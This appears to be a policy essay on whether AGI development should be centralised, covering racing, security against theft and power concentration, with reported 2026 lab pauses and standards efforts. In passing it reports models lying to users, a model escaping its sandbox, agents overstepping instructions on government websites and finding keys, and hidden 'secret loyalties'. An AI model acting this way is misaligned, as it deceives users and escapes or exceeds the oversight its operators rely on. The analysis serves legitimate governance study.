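Ordinary trade is enough when a buyer can describe the service, check that it has arrived and find another supplier. Chips, rented data centres and most deployment roughly meet these conditions, although ASML and the memory makers have few or no rivals. A government that wanted a share of these industries could support its own firms without joining an AI project. Trade between countries is less dependable when a government may interrupt it for security reasons, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Buyers can protect themselves somewhat by keeping a second supplier or an open-weight model ready.

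A consortium makes more sense when the result is too uncertain for anyone to write a complete contract, and when several partners each have something the others can't easily buy. EUV research met these conditions, as do shared safety tests and access to sensitive data in several countries. Members also need a lasting reason to cooperate. The space station's partners have one because their modules depend on one another. In AI, chip supplies and future model versions could provide such a reason, though probably a weaker one. Partners with similar skills may still join to share the cost, but comparative advantage is then a minor reason for the consortium.

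A single organisation is the natural choice when the work needs constant coordination and a leak would be very damaging, as in frontier pre-training. Supporters of a single national project must also show that the benefits of pooling outweigh the loss of independent teams. Comparative advantage can't settle that question. Specialisation can increase the total amount of training and testing, but the partners may use the gain to build dangerous models sooner instead of testing them more thoroughly.

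## What the number of projects does to safety and coordination

Labs can use extra capacity for testing or for speed, and their choice depends partly on how many rivals they have. In a 2024 essay for Forethought (revised March 2025), Davidson and Hadshar asked what would change if the West had one AGI project instead of several. The government could create a single project by merging the labs or by closing all but the leader. They use "the West" to mean mostly the United States, because they assume that only American and Chinese labs are in contention.

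They think it is very unclear whether having one project would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad. The answer depends on how it would affect racing, the theft of model weights and the concentration of power.

### Racing at home and with China

A merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but perhaps by less than expected, because teams inside the merged project could still compete. Regulation could also restrain several labs without merging them. Competition has good effects too, since rivals look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

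Anthropic's strategy relies on this "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how it works in hiring. He asks candidates who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and the method only works for practices that candidates can see and care about.

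One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay saw no race to the top in 2024. Labs were publishing safety research, but rarely the kind directly useful for products. The reader became more pessimistic in 2025, when several companies released models that plainly lied to users. Many customers, including the reader, kept using the models because they were more capable.

Racing with China is harder to predict. The longer America's lead, the less it needs to rush, so speeding up American AI could leave more time to slow down later. Pooling the labs' chips might lengthen the lead, but several things could cancel the gain:

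- China might merge its own labs in response, and might do it more efficiently.
- A merged American project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas.
- China might try to hold the project up, for example by blockading Taiwan.
- A government that had merged the labs to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

The last problem is the most serious, because a longer lead only helps safety if someone is willing to use it up.

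Some readers thought that a merger would slow AI down a great deal and counted this in its favour, since safety research would have longer to catch up. They cited nuclear fusion, where many groups tried different designs in the 1960s, but progress slowed sharply after most public money went to one design, the tokamak. Others replied that fusion had lacked the materials and electronics it needed, so the difficulty probably caused the centralisation rather than the reverse. Davidson and Hadshar accept that a slowdown could be useful, but they would not use bureaucracy to achieve it, because a badly run project would also be worse at safety.

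### A mathematical model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model to argue for fewer projects. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

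A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team wins, but the team behind it limits how careful it can be. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ.
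2. If it did that, it would win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − Δ.
3. If it stayed behind, the leader would succeed with probability *s*, so the second team would expect *s*(1 − *e*).
4. It therefore stays behind as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety is thus its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The effect of a merger on safety depends on which teams merge, not just on how many are left. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so its safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the top two merge and are at least as capable as the old leader, they lead the remaining team by at least 0.5, so safety rises to at least 0.5 and the risk falls to 50% or less. Merging the second and third teams instead wouldn't reduce the risk, because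 the leader would still be at most 0.1 ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Maximum 1, two teams | Maximum 1, five teams | Maximum 10, two teams | Maximum 10, five teams |
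|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually reduces safety. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

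More information also tends to raise the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Today's labs are nearer to the case where everyone knows everything, since anyone can test a released model, though labs can still hide unreleased ones. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another. They recommend merging teams and reducing enmity.

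### What the model leaves out

The remaining team doesn't respond to the merger in this example. If it worked harder and raised its capability from 0.5 to 0.9, safety would fall back to 0.1 and the merger would have achieved nothing. Davidson and Hadshar expect roughly this response from China. Bureaucracy could do the same damage by reducing the merged team's capability from 1.0 to 0.6, which would again leave a lead of only 0.1.

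The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention varying it as a possible refinement but don't do so. Suppose the two leading teams have enmity of only 0.2 towards each other, while the third has enmity of 1 towards both. The second team then allows the leader a safety level of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, and the third allows 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5. Safety is therefore 0.5 without a merger, and merging the top two without making them more capable would not raise it. Two American labs that trusted each other enough could get much of the benefit of a merger without merging.

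The model also leaves out regulators, thieves and shared safety research. A successful AI counts as a success whatever its owner does with it, so the model can't capture Davidson and Hadshar's biggest worry, that one group will gain too much power. Its percentages are useful for comparing situations, but they aren't forecasts.

### More projects, more chances of a misaligned system

Every lab that keeps going eventually builds an AI, although the race model assumes that only the winner does. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay compared this to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intended, and others are misaligned systems that pursue different goals. If one misaligned system can do damage that the aligned ones can't prevent or undo, the world should build as few systems as possible.

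The reader gave 5% as an example of the risk in a single draw. If each project has a separate 5% chance of building a catastrophic system, the total risk is:

- 5% with one project
- 1 − 0.95² = 9.8% with two
- 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% with six

Treating each project as an independent risk probably exaggerates the difference between one project and six, because labs that use similar methods may share the same flaws. If they all fail or succeed together, six projects are no riskier than one. A single project would also take a new risk each time it trained a more capable model, so its safety depends on how many advanced models it builds and how carefully it checks each one before starting the next.

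The argument also holds only if attack is easier than defence. The reader thought it was, because people are easy to kill and extort, and because technologies such as engineered viruses seem to favour the attacker. Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to build a safe system. She was more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one in a world that also had powerful aligned systems.

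Davidson went further and suggested that a single responsible lab, "one good apple", might save the rest. It could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, produce strong evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power, or show that safe methods can be commercially viable. The reader estimated that, if they happened, these would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. But the reader doubted that a company would give a valuable discovery to its competitors.

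Davidson thought one good system would matter more for the next few years, but that one bad system could matter more once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilisation. After the 2025 episode of the lying models, one of the two authors had become more worried about racing. That author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

### Security against theft

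A merged project would have fewer security systems and more money to spend on them, and it would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined thieves, who might attack before its defences were ready.

A larger project is also harder to keep secret. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of three labs with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and then hired heavily to beat China, the project might have 1,000 people, any of whom could leak. The original Manhattan Project was a single organisation with strict secrecy, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

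The same reader who compared AI projects to an urn offered a calculation for the other side. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of breaking into a merged project. With three labs, they might have to divide their effort, cutting their chance at each to 33%. But they would need to succeed only once, and their chance of doing so would be 1 − 0.67³ = 70%. The three labs would be as secure as the merged project only if the chance at each fell to about 21%.

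The reader made these numbers up, and the calculation assumes the break-ins are independent. Harris and Harris found that data centres share many suppliers, so one flaw in a common component might expose all three labs or none. Three labs would then be less vulnerable than the 70% figure suggests. The calculation also assumes that the labs' models are equally valuable. If one lab is clearly ahead, the security of the others matters less.

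Davidson and Hadshar agree that one project would probably be harder to steal from, but they think the question is whether several labs could be secure enough. They expect the US government could bring two to five projects up to the second-highest of five levels on a commonly used security scale, and perhaps to the highest. The government could also set strict rules and leave companies to pay for meeting them. Companies might do so because so much money is at stake, but officials would find it hard to check whether they had complied.

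Better security would deter most thieves, but it would do less to keep the model weights from China, which has more skill and money than criminals or small states. A merger of American projects might also convince China's leaders that AGI was worth almost any effort to steal.

### Three ways a merger concentrates power

A merger would remove the project's competitors. The merged project would have more resources than any single lab has now, and fewer outside experts would have both the skill to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Davidson and Hadshar are particularly worried about "secret loyalties". An AI system with a secret loyalty might give advice that subtly favoured its developers, or contain a hidden way for them to control it. Other labs with comparable models would be well placed to find such a loyalty. But competition can also help people who want to build one in, because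 a chief executive in a close race has a better excuse for skipping checks.

A merged project would also have less reason to sell its best models. Competing labs sell theirs because rivals would otherwise take their customers. Without rivals, the project could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the strongest for itself, leaving everyone else further behind. One reader pointed out that these high prices, along with lower pay for researchers who had nowhere else to work, could give the project more money and so bring AGI sooner.

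Finally, a single project would be closer to the government. A president can pay closer attention to one project than to five. A project and a government that worked together every day would be less able to restrain each other.

Good design could reduce all three effects. Many companies could sell products based on the project's models, as in the proposal to centralise only pre-training. Congress could ban the project from lobbying or buying media companies, and voting rules could limit any one member of an international version. But Davidson and Hadshar stress that those in charge can reverse policies like these, whereas competing labs have to sell good products to survive. They have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

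Having several labs does not guarantee that they stay independent or closely matched. In 2026 the US government showed that it could force a private lab to withdraw its models, so separate companies are less independent than they look. A lab whose AI improved itself quickly could also get far ahead of the others without any merger. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute.

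A merger could also spread power in one unusual case. If separate American labs would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a clumsy merger that slowed them down would let China keep more of its influence. Davidson and Hadshar don't give this case much weight.

### What the verdict depends on

Davidson and Hadshar guess that a merger would be bad because they think it would greatly concentrate power and don't expect large enough benefits to justify that. They think regulators could control most racing between Western labs, and that a merger would probably make racing with China worse.

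Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thinks humans will probably lose control of AI has less reason to care which humans own it, and more reason to want few projects and a single person who can stop them. Davidson and Hadshar argue that even then a merger might not help, because it could intensify the race with China. They also think some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

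They list other ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to protect several labs well enough, or to pass good regulations for them. China might not have enough compute to respond to a merger. Someone might also design a single project with safeguards that worked.

Part of the disagreement is about what "centralisation" means. The reader who used the urn comparison thought that rules strict enough to stop racing would amount to centralisation, because one body would decide who could train which models. Davidson and Hadshar use the term only for a single project that does all the pre-training. They would accept several labs building models if a central body had to approve each significantly more capable one. That arrangement is similar to a consortium and keeps most of the labs' independence. Another reader liked Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a coalition that would coordinate its training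 of several AGIs.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which arrangement is chosen. This seems right, but it doesn't help a government that has to choose before it knows which version it will get. A badly run merger is probably harder to reverse than bad regulation of separate labs, which is a reason to start with regulation.

### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay

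In 2026 separate labs showed they could stop some of their work without merging. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this first pause to July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

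OpenAI paused again in September, after its agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another they took public information from the financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

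OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident caused it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

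The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a 42-day delay to the training run pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the setback would still be less than a tenth of the delay. This is mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so staff can keep testing new methods and use them when the training run starts.

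The project expects more from waiting periods, during which a lab doesn't use a new frontier model to do research on its successors. These slow the process by which each model helps to build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. The project's median estimates of the effects are:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
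|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These forecasts are very uncertain and come from a single model, but they suggest that governments and labs should judge a pause by which activities stop, since a long pause in one activity can do less than a short one in another. Some critics think all of this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping.

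The pauses are modest evidence for a race to the top. OpenAI paused twice and was still one of the three leading developers in December, so a lab can pause briefly without losing its place among the leaders. But both labs chose their own dates and conditions and could resume whenever they liked.

### A shared standards body, and possible laws

In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a more permanent arrangement, a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), but now plan to go ahead without it. They hope to launch by the end of 2026 or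 early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The most detailed account of the plan is a Chinese news report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, define how labs should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. Its founders haven't agreed whether it should test models itself, since a centre in the Commerce Department already does some of that.

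The standards body that top AI companies have discussed would be a small consortium for safety, in which rivals share standards but keep their own models. It could reduce the pressure to cut corners, because each lab would know that the others faced the same tests. But none of its reported functions would let it order members to stop training. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside at first, and some people in the industry fear that the leading companies could use the standards to keep competitors out. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea.

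Companies have also signed broader promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in December to ten principles for responsible development, after talks that began at a meeting with King Charles III. The five companies reached agreement quickly, in about two months, but the principles are general and require little of them.

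Laws could bind the companies that stay outside a joint project. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. These measures are close to what Davidson and Hadshar wanted in place of a merger, though Congress has not passed any of the bills.

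### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American rules can't restrain Chinese labs. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for an international agency, similar to the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect the most advanced AI projects. The American and Chinese governments have taken much smaller steps. Condon reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. The White House also announced a hotline for reporting incidents. Afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there.

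The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it would not slow either country's research, and neither government has promised to limit training.

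Several readers of Davidson and Hadshar's essay argued for combining the American and Chinese efforts. One author agreed that the case for this was probably stronger than for merging only the American labs, since the US government can regulate competition at home but not abroad. The author also thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to combine their efforts.

### How long each arrangement could pause

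A lab acting alone can pause for about as long as its lead over the next lab if it wants to stay in front, and Amodei puts that lead at a few months at most. A merged American project would only have to stay ahead of China, and he puts the lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. On those figures, a merger could allow a pause several months longer. But if the lead over Chinese models is only about three months, as Raschka estimates, a merger might add almost nothing.

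The American labs could get the same extra time by agreeing to pause together, or through a licensing law that applied to all of them. They would have to trust one another or an inspector, and so far they have no such agreement. A merger would make a pause easier to order, because there would be only one project to stop. But merging would take time, and China might use that time to catch up.

Lifland thinks none of these pauses is long enough. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the number of American projects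 matters much less than whether the United States and China can reach an agreement that each can verify.

If shorter pauses are useful, it matters who can order them. OpenAI stopped its training in September without needing the government's permission. The managers of a merged national project would probably have needed that permission, and in the same month the president was ruling out any measure to slow American AI.
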